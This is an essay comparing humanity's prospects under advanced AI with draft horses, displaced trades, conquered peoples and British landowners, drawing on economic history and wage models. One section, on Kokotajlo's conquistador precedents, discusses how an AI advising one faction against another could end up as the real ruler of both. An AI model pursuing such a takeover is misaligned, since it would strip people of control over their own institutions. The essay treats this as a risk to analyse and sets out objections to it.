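Tractors took longer to replace horses because the early ones were huge and, though they could plow and harrow, couldn't weed between rows of growing corn without crushing it. In 1915 the manufacturer International Harvester told customers they would always need some horses for light jobs. The Farmall, a tractor that could work between the rows, went on sale in 1924, and rubber tires, which made tractors useful for hauling, followed in 1932. In 1940, 53 percent of farms still had horses or mules but no tractor, and fewer than 5 percent had a tractor but neither horses nor mules. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that most farms no longer needed horses by the early 1940s. Horses did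 not keep a lasting role in farm work, although the jobs tractors still couldn't do in 1920 were good reasons to expect one.

### When an owner keeps a horse

An owner who cares only about money keeps a horse for work as long as

$$v \geq f + c + k$$

where $v$ is the value of its work in a year, $f$ is the cost of feed, $c$ is the cost of care (stabling, the vet and the owner's time), and $k$ is the yearly cost of the capital tied up in the animal. The engine matters because it limits $v$. However useful plowing is, nobody will pay more for a horse to do it than a tractor would cost for the same field.

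$k$ is zero for an existing horse with no resale value, but for a new horse it must cover the cost of rearing it. As engines get cheaper, breeding horses therefore becomes unprofitable before keeping existing ones does.

A hypothetical horse works 100 days a year for ten years. Without engines, its work is worth $1 a day. Feed costs $50 a year and care costs $30. Rearing a replacement costs $150, or $15 for each working year if we ignore interest. Feed gets cheaper as engines spread because fewer horses eat it, so we assume its cost falls to $40 a year and then to $35.

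| Cost of a horse's daily work by engine | Value of the horse's year | Feed and care | Left over | Most a young horse is worth | Owner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $100 | $80 | $20 | $200 | Keep and breed |
| $0.90 | $90 | $80 | $10 | $100 | Keep, but don't breed |
| $0.75 | $75 | $70 | $5 | $50 | Keep, but don't breed |
| $0.60 | $60 | $65 | −$5 | Nothing | Get rid of it |

At $1.50 the engine has no effect on horses, and it could improve for decades without changing that. At 90 cents a horse's work still covers its upkeep, but nobody would spend $150 to rear another. At 75 cents the work covers upkeep only because feed is cheaper. At 60 cents the work no longer covers upkeep, even with cheaper feed, because care still costs $30.

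The American market behaved much like this. Olmstead and Rhode compare the price of a grown horse with the cost of rearing one. They estimate that a lasting 10 percent drop in the ratio of price to rearing cost reduced the number of colts relative to the herd by 7 to 9 percent. Adjusted for inflation, horses were worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. In six important breeding states, the number of registered stallions and jacks (male donkeys used to breed mules) typically fell by more than two thirds in about ten years. By the mid-1920s, horses usually made up only 15 to 30 percent of new investment in farm power, although they still did most of the work. These figures support Jones's idea of a sudden change better than his own do.

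Cheap horses also slowed the spread of tractors. In the part of the South from Kentucky to Mississippi, only 1.3 percent of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices had halved since 1920 because animals displaced from northern farms and cities were coming onto the market. Caterpillar dealers in California shipped the horses they took in trade to the South to keep them off the local market. With horses so cheap, southern farmers could put off buying tractors.

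Feed prices fell too, but feed was only part of the cost of keeping a horse. Farmers also spent a great deal of time looking after animals. By 1944, according to USDA estimates that Olmstead and Rhode use, American farms were spending about 760 million fewer hours a year on this than around 1920. Tractors made oats cheaper, but they didn't make this labor cheaper, and rising wages made it more expensive. Similarly, advanced AI might make food and clothing very cheap, but that wouldn't save a worker whose rent stayed high.

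### The comparison with human labor

The economist Wassily Leontief did the most to popularize the comparison. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he first used horses to explain how productivity statistics can mislead. As tractors replaced horses, the harvest per remaining horse kept rising, so horses were becoming more productive by the usual measure even as farmers needed them less and less. The same can happen to people, as in Acemoglu and Johnson's example of the automated mill. In a 1982 article quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), Leontief predicted that human labor would lose its ancient status as "principal factor of production".

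Leontief's best-known sentence appeared in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the website Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted. He wrote that "the role of humans as the most important factor of production" was "bound to diminish", just as the role of horses in farming "was first diminished and then eliminated by the introduction of tractors". Earlier machines had replaced muscle but needed people to guide them, which made workers more valuable. He argued that computers were starting to do the guiding.

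Leontief also saw that lower wages could only delay automation. He wrote that smaller rations of oats could have delayed the tractor in the same way, but machines keep improving, while a ration can only shrink so far.

His timing was poor. American unemployment exceeded 10 percent in 1982, when he was developing these ideas, and has generally been far lower since. That counts against his view that the computers of the 1980s were already displacing workers as tractors had displaced horses. It is weaker evidence about machines that can do most human mental work, which did not exist then.

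Gregory Clark, whose wage series for English builders is one of the more optimistic ones, wrote in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. He pointed out that there was always a wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

In 2015 Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* used the example of horses to challenge economists' usual reassurance that machines lower prices, leaving customers with money to spend on other things, and that this spending creates new jobs. The article observed that the same reasoning would have led people a century earlier to expect new work for horses.

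Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), took the comparison seriously but thought Leontief had missed several differences. They noted that people can own property and vote, and stressed that people often want other people's company. Regulars go to a bar partly for the welcome, and a good coach motivates in a way that a video can't. This still seems a strong point. They also expected human labor to be safe for at least another decade because people have common sense and can come up with useful ideas. They were right about the decade, but AI has since narrowed both advantages a great deal.

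They also left farming and tractors out of Leontief's sentence, which makes it sound like a claim about horses everywhere. Others cut it further. Edwards (2026), in the Fortune article *‘Humans could go the way of horses’*, notes that people now widely credit Leontief with the line in that headline, a shortened version of what he wrote.

Jones applied the comparison to his own job. He was one of the first researchers at Anthropic, and in 2024 he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new hires. That December the company's AI, Claude, became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, Jones was getting 80 percent fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month at, by his estimate, a thousandth of his cost. People were asking far more questions than before, and Claude was answering almost all of the additional ones. Travel also grew enormously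 after 1920, but horses did not benefit. Answering questions was only part of Jones's job, however, and he still had the rest.

Edwards reports a less alarming estimate from two Goldman Sachs economists, Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong. They think AI could automate a quarter of all working hours and displace 6 to 7 percent of jobs over the period in which firms adopt it, raising unemployment by about 0.6 percentage points at its peak. They also find that only 40 percent of workers are in occupations that existed 85 years ago. They derive the job losses from the past relationship between productivity gains and displacement. A similar calculation for horses in 1900, based on sixty years of canals and railways, would have predicted little displacement. The estimate is a reasonable guide if AI resembles earlier technologies, but we can't use it to determine whether AI will resemble them.

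### Are people better placed than horses were?

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok makes the fullest case that people are in a different position from horses. In *What About The Horses?* (2025), he argues first that engines were almost perfect substitutes for horses, whereas AI is an imperfect substitute for people. In his sense, a perfect substitute replaces the other at the same rate in every task. An AI that does the work of a thousand programmers but only two economists is an imperfect substitute, and both sides can gain if people specialize in what they are least bad at. Even workers with and without college degrees are far from perfect substitutes for each other.

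The history doesn't support Tabarrok's account of horses. Olmstead and Rhode describe horses and tractors as imperfect substitutes for the first few decades. A tractor of 1920 was excellent at plowing and useless at cultivating corn, which is the same uneven pattern he sees in AI. This gave horses another twenty years or so of work on many farms. The advantage was temporary because manufacturers kept improving tractors at the jobs they did badly.

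His argument could still hold if the unevenness never went away. It relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything can do useful work by taking on the tasks where the gap is smallest. But the principle doesn't guarantee any minimum wage. Suppose a person can draft 2 contracts or make 10 home visits to the sick in a day, while a robot can draft 200 contracts or make 20 visits. The robot is a hundred times as productive at contracts but only twice as productive at visits, so the person should make visits. Those ten visits free the robot to spend half a day on contracts.

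The person's earnings then depend on the value of half a robot-day. If robots are scarce and a full day of one brings in $200, the visits are worth up to $100. But if anyone can build and run another robot for $40 a day, competition pushes the value of the visits down to $20. Someone who needs $30 a day to live on would then have a comparative advantage and a job offer but still not earn enough to eat. Textbook examples of trade between two countries avoid this result because neither country can manufacture more workers when it would be profitable.

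Tabarrok accepts part of this. He writes that people may produce more as AI spreads, but the price of what they make could fall even faster. He therefore relies on two further differences between people and horses. People can use new technology and capital, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. People will also own the AI, he argues, and spend much of their new income on things that other people make, such as restaurant meals and healthcare.

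Horses did benefit from new technology for a long time. A horse could tow about fifty times as much on a canal as it could pull on a road, and horse-drawn mowers made it more useful on a farm. Horses also became stronger over the nineteenth century as breeders selected heavier animals. But they couldn't learn a new job once the tractor arrived. People are far more adaptable, which is probably the best reason to expect them to do better. Adaptability helps most if there are still jobs that a person can learn faster or more cheaply than a machine can.

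Tabarrok names some conditions under which he would be wrong. One is that AI stops getting much smarter while robotics advances quickly, producing fairly expensive robots that replace workers without adding much to growth. Another is that people come to spend most of their income on something only AI can supply, such as status goods in virtual worlds. He considers both unlikely.

### A wage model with tools and robots

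A simple model shows what is at stake in the claim about capital. Suppose firms can make the same goods in two ways, either with people using tools or with robots alone. Total output is

$$Y = A_h L^{\alpha} K_h^{1-\alpha} + A_r K_r$$

where $L$ is the number of workers, $K_h$ is the capital invested in their tools, and $K_r$ is the capital invested in robots. $A_h$ and $A_r$ measure how productive each method is, and $\alpha$ is usually about two thirds.

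Investors put their money wherever it earns more, so they move it between tools and robots until an extra dollar earns the same in both. In that position the wage, meaning what one more worker adds to output, is

$$w = \alpha A_h \left(\frac{(1-\alpha)A_h}{A_r}\right)^{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha$ at two thirds, the exponent is one half. If robots become four times as productive and nothing else changes, the wage halves. It falls because investors have moved so much money into robots that each worker has only an eighth as much equipment as before, even though workers are no less skilled.

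In this model, the total capital stock doesn't appear in the wage formula. More investment raises output and profits but doesn't affect the wage, because every extra dollar goes into robots. Tabarrok, by contrast, expects AI to encourage investment and that investment to raise wages.

Wages can still grow if people's methods improve fast enough. Wages hold steady when $A_h$ grows a third as fast as $A_r$, so if robots improve by 10 percent a year, people's methods have to improve by about 3.3 percent a year to keep wages from falling. If people's methods improve by only 2 percent, wages fall by about 2 percent a year and halve in roughly 35 years.

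These results depend on strong assumptions. People and robots make the same single product, so the model leaves out customers who want a human coach or nurse. Robots need only capital, not land or human supervision, and investors can turn tools into robots without loss. Robots must already be good enough to be worth building, since below that point their progress has no effect on wages. If AI mostly helps people work better, $A_h$ could rise quickly and wages with it. If robots compete with people for land and energy, workers could do worse than the formula implies. The model shows that wages can fall indefinitely in an economy that is getting richer, even though everyone who wants a job has one, but its assumptions make it no use as a forecast.

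### The species, the workforce and the animals

The domestic horse was never in danger as a species, but the working population almost disappeared. Olmstead and Rhode cite a government survey that found 5.3 million horses and similar animals in the United States in 1999, about a fifth as many as in 1910. More of these animals lived on farms than in 1960, and nearly all were there for recreation.

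Most individual horses seem to have grown old. Around 1930 the country needed about 1.3 million colts a year, including mules, to keep numbers steady, and breeders were producing half that many. This shortfall alone would shrink the herd by about 650,000 a year, close to the average fall of about 620,000 a year during the 1920s. Reduced breeding can therefore explain that decade's decline without owners killing large numbers of healthy animals. The average age of the herd rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

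Later horses fared worse. In *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, Csorba (1959) reports that the number of animals slaughtered for pet food equaled 6 percent of the yearly fall in the total number of horses and mules in 1940, and 49 percent in 1956. From 1940 to 1958, federally inspected plants slaughtered about 3.4 million horses and mules, while the total fell by 11.4 million. Slaughter's true share of deaths was lower than these percentages suggest, because new colts replaced some of the animals that died, so the total fell by less than the number of deaths. But the figures also leave out any slaughter outside inspected plants.

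Many owners kept horses that no longer earned what they cost to keep. On two thirds of the farms that still worked their horses in 1956, the horses worked fewer than ten days that year. Olmstead and Rhode think farmers' attachment to their horses slowed the switch to tractors.

The number of working horses fell mainly because owners bred fewer of them, just as the number of artisans in English bootmaking fell mainly because fewer boys entered the trade. But the boys who didn't become bootmakers still needed some other living, whereas the colts that nobody bred never existed. Horse numbers could adjust quietly because owners controlled breeding, but employers don't decide how many children people have. If the value of human work fell below the cost of living, the population would not automatically fall to match, and people already alive would need another source of income. The collapse in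 the horse population is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to the human population, even if the collapse in demand for horses' work is a good guide to what could happen to jobs.

Some people take comfort from the horses that remain. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* argues that most surviving horses are here because people like them. It says that a similar collapse among humans, with over 80 percent gone, would be the worst event in history, and that there would be even fewer horses if people could buy artificial ones that were cheaper, friendlier and more fun to ride. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superhuman AI to have little use for people and probably no fondness for them.

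The history of horses can't settle that last prediction, which is about what AI will want, but the rest of the answer fits the record well. Affection led many farmers to keep their old horses, and it now supports several million riding horses. It did much less to keep up the total number of horses, because farmers who were fond of their horses still didn't breed replacements.

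## Which unit fits humanity under advanced AI

Advanced AI would be able to do nearly all the work, including the thinking, that humans do. Knowing what separated the groups that came through earlier changes well from those that didn't helps in choosing a historical comparison for people in that position. The table lists five features and the outcome for each of the seven cases. Telephone operators and bootmakers have separate rows because they fared so differently. A working life is roughly forty years for a person and ten to fifteen for a horse.

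| Group | Other work to move to | Ownership of the new technology | Political voice | Who decided on adoption | Speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British workers as a whole | Plenty, eventually | Very few owned mills | Few could vote before 1867 | Mill owners | About two working lives | Slow gains, then large ones |
| Hand-loom weavers | Little for older men | None | Petitions | Mill owners | About one working life | Pay collapsed |
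| Telephone operators | Mainly office and restaurant work | None | Vote at 21 | AT&T | One night in each city | Losses, worst for women over 25 |
| English bootmakers | Factory jobs, mostly in two counties | Few owned factories | Many men could vote by 1884 | Manufacturers | One and a half working lives | Most kept their work |
| Indian hand spinners and weavers | Mainly farm labor | A few merchants owned mills | None | Mill owners in Britain, later in India | About one working life for spinners | Most hand spinning ended, much weaving survived |
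| Bison nations | Some, but officials restricted it | None | None in Washington | Tanners and hide hunters | About ten years | Hunger and lasting poverty |
| First farmers and Europe's foragers | Farming, for foragers who could join in | Farmers had it, foragers rarely | Unknown | Farming households | Many lifetimes | Farmers multiplied, most western foraging peoples vanished |
| Draft horses | None | None | None | Their owners | About three working lives on farms | Few successors |

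For people already in a trade, how they fared is most closely linked to how fast the change came. Bootmakers had sixty years and mostly kept their work, while older telephone operators lost theirs overnight and often never found anything as good. Access to other work matters about as much. British workers as a whole could eventually move into factories, railways and offices, but a weaver of fifty often couldn't, and government agents kept many Plains people from looking for other work.

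Draft horses don't fit the pattern on speed. Their numbers fell slowly enough for many to grow old, but the working population still almost disappeared. Slow change apparently protects a group's members better than the group itself. The first farmers are also an exception. They had the new technology and adopted it themselves, yet in many places they seem to have been shorter and sicker than foragers.

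The vote made less difference than one might expect. British wages began to rise about 25 years before most urban working men could vote, and telephone operators over 21 could vote, but this did not delay the dial telephone. The effect of ownership is hard to judge from the table because almost no one in the displaced groups owned the machines that replaced them.

Several features also occur together. The bison nations had no vote, no share in the tanneries and no permission to move, so nobody can say how much each of these contributed. The table is more useful for deciding what to look for than for calculating odds.

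### If AI remains a tool

The nation is the right unit if the economy still needs human workers. Firms that use AI would then hire more people as they grow, and the gains would reach most people through wages and lower prices. Britain's history suggests this could take decades, as it did during Engels' pause, but workers on average would end up much better off.

So far, people do most of the producing and most of the buying in the American economy. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay has stayed near 60 percent of national income for over a century, while consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of it. Earlier machines left people in both roles because they made workers more efficient or took over narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over that judgment as well.

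A steady labor share of income would be a good sign, but not a sufficient one. In early nineteenth-century Britain, labor's share hardly fell, yet workers still waited decades before their pay could buy much more.

Even if AI remains a tool, its effects could differ greatly between countries. In the nineteenth century, Britain had the mills, the profits and the factory jobs, while India's hand spinners mostly faced competition. A country that relies on selling office work abroad and has no AI industry of its own could find itself closer to India's position than to Britain's.

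### If AI replaces some trades

A trade is a better comparison than a nation if AI automates some occupations and leaves others alone. The evidence on jobs so far roughly fits this pattern. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published a study of American payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

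That resembles English bootmaking, where existing workers stayed but young men stopped joining the trade. The same pattern would appear if firms had hired too many junior programmers during the pandemic and then cut back, although the study's controls were meant to account for shocks to particular firms. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found that AI chatbots had practically no effect on earnings or hours. Both studies cover only the years before the much more capable systems of 2026.

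Forecasts from 2026 differ mainly about speed. Goldman Sachs economists expect AI to displace 6 to 7 percent of jobs, which would mean trouble for particular trades in an economy that otherwise carries on. The late November Irish Times opinion column *The speed at which AI might reduce demand for labour* (2026) is gloomier and warns that a fast enough fall in demand for workers could leave society in a precarious position.

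AI could arrive at either of the speeds in the table. A company can give new software to all its offices on the same day, much as AT&T switched a whole city in one night. But reorganizing the work around it may take years, and until then older employees may be the only ones who know how things are done. Jones, the Anthropic researcher who compared himself to a horse, stopped getting most of his usual questions within months but kept the rest of his job.

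The comparison with a trade stops working as AI spreads to more trades. Hand-loom weavers' daughters could go into the mills because the machines there still needed people to tend them. Displaced programmers can retrain as nurses or electricians only while machines can't do those jobs more cheaply, and they would be competing with everyone else retraining for the same jobs.

We couldn't tell from rising wages in the early years which comparison is right. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a model in which AI steadily takes over the remaining tasks. Wages rise at first, because machines make people more productive at the tasks that are left, and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. The model is deliberately simple, but two of the historical cases followed a similar course. Hand-loom weavers prospered for years on cheap machine-made yarn, and the number of farm horses peaked in 1918,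 after more than a century of steam engines.

### If decisions pass to others

People could keep their jobs and still lose control over what happens to them. The best comparison would then be a conquered people. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) used three conquests to argue that a small group can take over a large part of the world without an overwhelming advantage.

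Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage and governed the capital through him until the inhabitants drove the Spaniards out. In 1521 he returned with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, and won. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized its emperor at a supposedly peaceful meeting, and later ruled through a puppet emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese troops, captured ports around the Indian Ocean from enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

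Kokotajlo doubts that weapons explain all this. If Cortés had handed his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo thinks experience made the difference. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports along the African coast, while their opponents had never dealt with anything similar. He suggests that an AI might get the same benefit from being cleverer. It could advise one group in a struggle with another and end up as the real ruler of both.

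Some readers objected that disease accounted for much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox was spreading through Mexico before the final assault, and the Incas had just been through an epidemic and a civil war. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might need a time of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. Afonso is his best evidence, because neither plague nor civil war helped him. But Afonso wanted harbors rather than whole empires, and he failed to take Aden in 1513.

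Kokotajlo also denies that he picked unusual successes, saying the conquistadors didn't have many failures, but some of their expeditions failed badly. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four are known to have survived. Small forces could conquer empires, but this was much riskier than three famous victories suggest.

The Mexican case is probably most useful for showing how people can help cause their own loss of power. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, had good reasons to fight the Aztecs, and together they won. Afterward the Spaniards broke their treaties and took control of the whole region. Something similar could happen if each company or government sensibly accepted help from AI against its rivals.

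A more gradual example comes from Bengal. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the right to collect the province's taxes, and for some years a local prince remained the official ruler while the Company controlled the money. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians in much the same position. They would still hold votes and sign bills, but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law was.

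These conquests differ from the AI case in two important ways. The conquerors came to get rich, whereas a main dispute about AI systems is whether they will have aims that conflict with people's. The conquerors also needed the people they conquered. Spaniards wanted workers for farms and mines, and the Company wanted taxpayers. This didn't save Mexicans from epidemics or Bengalis from famine, but it gave their rulers a reason to keep them alive that owners of advanced AI might not have.

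### If AI can do nearly all human work

Draft horses are the closest match for people whose work an employer can replace in any job for less than it costs to keep them. Kulveit and colleagues answer the argument from past adaptation by considering how such replacement would affect everything else that people depend on. They argue that institutions treated people fairly well in the past largely because those institutions couldn't run without people.

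A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for pay, and because the customer has earned a wage too. Nobody in the chain has to care about anyone else. Governments similarly needed taxes, soldiers and educated workers, so over time many of them built schools and extended political rights. Dictators also depend on police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could do the work that baristas, taxpayers and police do now.

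Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states" as evidence. These are countries whose governments live off oil or similar income. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and have less reason to listen to anyone else. The historical cases also offer some support. British workers' pay rose at a time when most of them could not vote but their employers needed them. The United States needed little labor from Plains peoples, and it did not enforce the treaties that protected their hunting.

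Norway doesn't fit this theory well. It was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Rich countries also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom will never work again. So institutions can go on serving people after the economic reason to do so has weakened. But pensioners vote and have working children, and the Norwegian government still relies on Norwegians to collect its taxes and staff its army. Neither example involves a state that is close to being able to do without people.

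What people would lose depends on how far disempowerment went. In relative disempowerment, they might live better than they do now, on dividends or government payments, while most of the economy shifted to projects they neither chose nor understood. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better tools for making and sharing art than ever and stronger ties between tribes, but little influence in the countries where they live. The comparison makes the bison nations' experience sound better than it was. They went hungry first, and incomes on their reservations are still about a quarter below those of other Native nations.

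Absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, could happen if AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or if firms stopped maintaining supply chains that served only human customers. Some things could still be very cheap (Kulveit and colleagues mention entertainment and pleasant drugs), but these wouldn't meet basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues think that taxing AI and sharing out the money would help with incomes but could make the political problem worse. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. If citizens depend on government payments instead, officials could threaten to cut off anyone who causes trouble.

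### Would people let it happen?

Critics of this account think it leaves out politics. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as if it developed by its own logic and society merely received it. All the feedback loops they describe make things worse. A society that saw itself losing influence would argue about it, organize, strike and possibly revolt, and any of these could change how firms and governments use AI.

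Part of Jedlička's point is that public reactions to AI will depend on what people think it is doing. Even a sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Similarly, when a company lays off staff, whether voters blame AI may matter more than whether AI was the real cause. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause before any such AI exists.

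He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter AI laws and a stronger tradition of protecting workers, China's ruling party controls companies and public debate more tightly, and the United States has mostly left the industry to itself. So a single worldwide slide into disempowerment seems unlikely to him. He instead imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and people it has pushed out. Many of those pushed out would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than hand-loom weavers were.

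It is fair to call the story too smooth, but Kulveit and colleagues do discuss some forms of resistance, including taxes on AI, limits on what it may own and requirements for human oversight. They doubt that these measures will hold, because firms and countries that restrain themselves will fall behind those that don't, and because AI could help a government prevent protests.

Jedlička's historical examples, the Luddites and the Swing riots, give his argument only moderate support, and he accepts that their direct effects were often short-lived. The weavers who broke power looms in 1826 didn't save their trade. The Swing rioters, farm laborers who destroyed threshing machines in southern England from 1830, were probably the most successful. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, who wrote the standard history of the riots, concluded that the machines didn't return on the old scale. But labor in those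 villages was so cheap that farmers lost little by threshing by hand. An employer whose machines do the work at a hundredth of the cost would have far more reason to fight to keep them.

If advanced AI is coming, the resistance that Jedlička expects would have the best chance of success before it arrives. A strike works only while somebody needs the strikers' labor. Hollywood's screenwriters won contractual limits on the use of AI by striking in 2023, when studios still needed them to write scripts.

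### Landowners who kept their money

Weavers and horses owned no share of the machines that replaced them. Many people hope humanity would do better because humans own the capital and could live off the returns. The AI researcher Beren Millidge disputes this in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). He compares humanity to the landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of Parliament, and left it with much less of both.

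Millidge gives several reasons why owners lose their position in a new kind of economy:

- The valuable assets change. Land gave way to factories and railways, and today's shares and houses may give way to things that don't exist yet.
- Investors can't buy a slice of everything, because much of the growth happens in new firms that are closed to outsiders or don't need outside money.
- Owners can't tell exactly what each venture is worth, so some of the gains always go to the people, or AIs, who run it.
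- Managers know far more about a business than its shareholders do, and would have an even bigger advantage if they were AIs.

He adds that even a small leak is fatal in the long run. If 1 percent of the value goes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share shrinks toward zero. How quickly this happens depends on what a "round" is. Suppose all capital earns a return $g$ each year, everyone reinvests, and AIs end up with a fraction $\ell$ of the yearly gains on human-owned capital. The human share $s$ then changes according to

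$$s_{t+1} = s_t\left(1 - \frac{g\,\ell}{1+g}\right)$$

If capital returns 10 percent a year and 1 percent of the gains leak away from people, the human share of wealth takes about 760 years to halve. If 50 percent leak away, which is closer to Millidge's guess about real economies, it takes 15 years. The economy roughly quadruples in that time, so people's wealth doubles even as their share halves. But if they also spend 5 percent of their capital each year, their wealth doesn't grow, and any rise in the price of land or energy makes them poorer.

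British landowners started from a very strong position. According to the historian Evans, about 7,000 people in a population of 32 million owned over 80 percent of the United Kingdom's land in 1873. Then cheap grain arrived from overseas, especially from the American prairies. F. M. L. Thompson found that many landowners' farm incomes fell steeply in the fifteen or twenty years after 1878, sometimes by half.

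Some families used marriage to escape financial trouble. Naked Capitalism's *The Downton Abbey Effect* (2021) reports that as farm prices fell, British aristocrats married more American heiresses and fewer daughters of untitled British landowners. Rothery notes that other landed families invested in mines, railways and urban property, and describes one Devon family that turned its land into more liquid investments at the end of the First World War. By one much-repeated estimate, a quarter of England's land changed hands between 1917 and 1921, much of it going to its tenant farmers, though some historians think that figure is too high.

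They lost political power more completely. Landowners dominated Parliament for most of the nineteenth century, but Macmillan's *The British Aristocracy* describes the repeal of the Corn Laws in the 1840s as an early sign of decline. In 1911 the House of Lords gave up its veto over most legislation, after the government threatened to create hundreds of new peers to outvote the existing ones. According to the House of Lords Library, a 1999 law removed most hereditary peers but let up to 92 stay, and an act that received royal assent in March 2026 removed the right of the rest to sit there.

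Their money lasted much better. Bond and Morton (2023), in *A Reconsideration of the Economic Decline of the British Aristocracy 1858-2018*, found records of what 3,074 hereditary peers left when they died. Peers' fortunes didn't begin to shrink until after the First World War, decades later than most historians had thought, and then shrank along with those of other rich people. *The British aristocracy*, in The Conversation, gives the average fortune in today's money as over £20 million in the early twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War and nearly £15 million in the decade after 2008. That still puts the average peer in the richest 1 percent.

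Bond and Morton also found no link between peers' wealth and the price of farmland. This is less surprising than it sounds because their figures leave out settled land, which families had legally tied up for their heirs and which made up most of the great estates. They argue that income from such land ended up in the personal fortunes they did measure. Even so, the figures are a better guide to how comfortably peers lived than to what happened to their estates.

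Peers lost their veto before they lost much of their wealth, and the order may have mattered. The top rate of inheritance tax rose from 8 percent in 1894 to 40 percent in 1920 and 80 percent by 1950. The wars would probably have pushed taxes up anyway, but a class that still controlled Parliament might have arranged to pay less.

When Millidge reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong as *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, readers disagreed about what the example of the nobility shows. One said their heirs are still very rich, so the example counts against the essay's argument. Another replied that this considered only the survivors, and mentioned the French royal family and China's Qing dynasty. Both have a point, since British aristocrats stayed rich in a country that had no revolution, whereas Russia's lost nearly everything in 1917. Millidge's claim is about control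 rather than living standards, and he thinks a minor rich person with a country house today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several hundred years ago.

A third reader raises a more serious objection. If people learn to build AI that reliably does what its owners want, much of the leak disappears. It would be as if aristocrats had held a share of all industrialists and workers, and that share had devoted itself to enriching them. Millidge's argument is strongest for AIs that act for themselves, and he thinks people should avoid creating those.

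Britain's landowners also had an advantage that humanity might lack, because the industrialists who overtook them owned property too and wanted the law to protect it. AI systems that held most of the power might not share human shareholders' interest in protecting property. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it contradictory to imagine AI dominating the economy while property law stays the same.

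### Always a human winner

In every human case, the people who gained from the new technology were human. Mill owners displaced weavers, farmers displaced foragers, and hide hunters destroyed the livelihood of the bison nations. The species as a whole therefore never lost, and its history contains no case of something else displacing it.

Humanity's record of adapting to new technology is much less reassuring than it first appears. A technology that people own and run, and whose products they buy, can ruin any number of human groups without leaving the species worse off, because other people collect the gains. We can learn little from two centuries of such technologies about one that might not need people to run it. The lack of a precedent is no evidence that AI will displace humanity, but the species' past success can't settle whether it will.

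The record is also perfect only if "humanity" means our own species. Neanderthals made tools, used fire and lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years. They vanished about 40,000 years ago, not long after modern humans spread through the region, and survive only as a small part of the DNA of people living today. Researchers disagree about how much modern humans contributed to their disappearance, so this isn't a clear case of displacement.

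An obvious reply is that AI has human owners too. If they keep control of it, there will again be human winners, and the useful unit will be class, divided by who owns AI. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarizes such an argument from the blog No Set Gauge. Once AI does all the work, including starting companies, nobody can get rich by working. Everyone has equally good AI advisers and so earns the same rate of return on their wealth. Someone who starts out a thousand times richer than his neighbor will therefore stay a thousand times richer forever, however fast the economy grows.

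This removes the route by which British factory owners overtook the landlords. Dwarkesh Patel and Philip Trammell also expect extreme inequality and propose a global tax on capital, according to Slashdot. Thompson disagrees, partly because people found new and valuable things to do after machines took over most farm work. This repeats the argument from past adaptation, which is weak if AI can do the new things as well.

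Equal returns are a strong assumption, since rich investors often get into deals that others can't, and people spend and give away money at different rates. But the main point doesn't depend on it, because most people own little apart from a home and perhaps a pension, and their biggest asset is their ability to work. If that loses its value, they are in the position of the weavers rather than the landowners, and their gains from AI depend on what the owners or the government choose to pay them.

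Class therefore seems the best unit as long as people control AI and the law protects what they own. The British case gives some hope for the class without property, because workers eventually got higher pay, shorter hours and the vote, but they got these from employers who needed their labour to run the mills.

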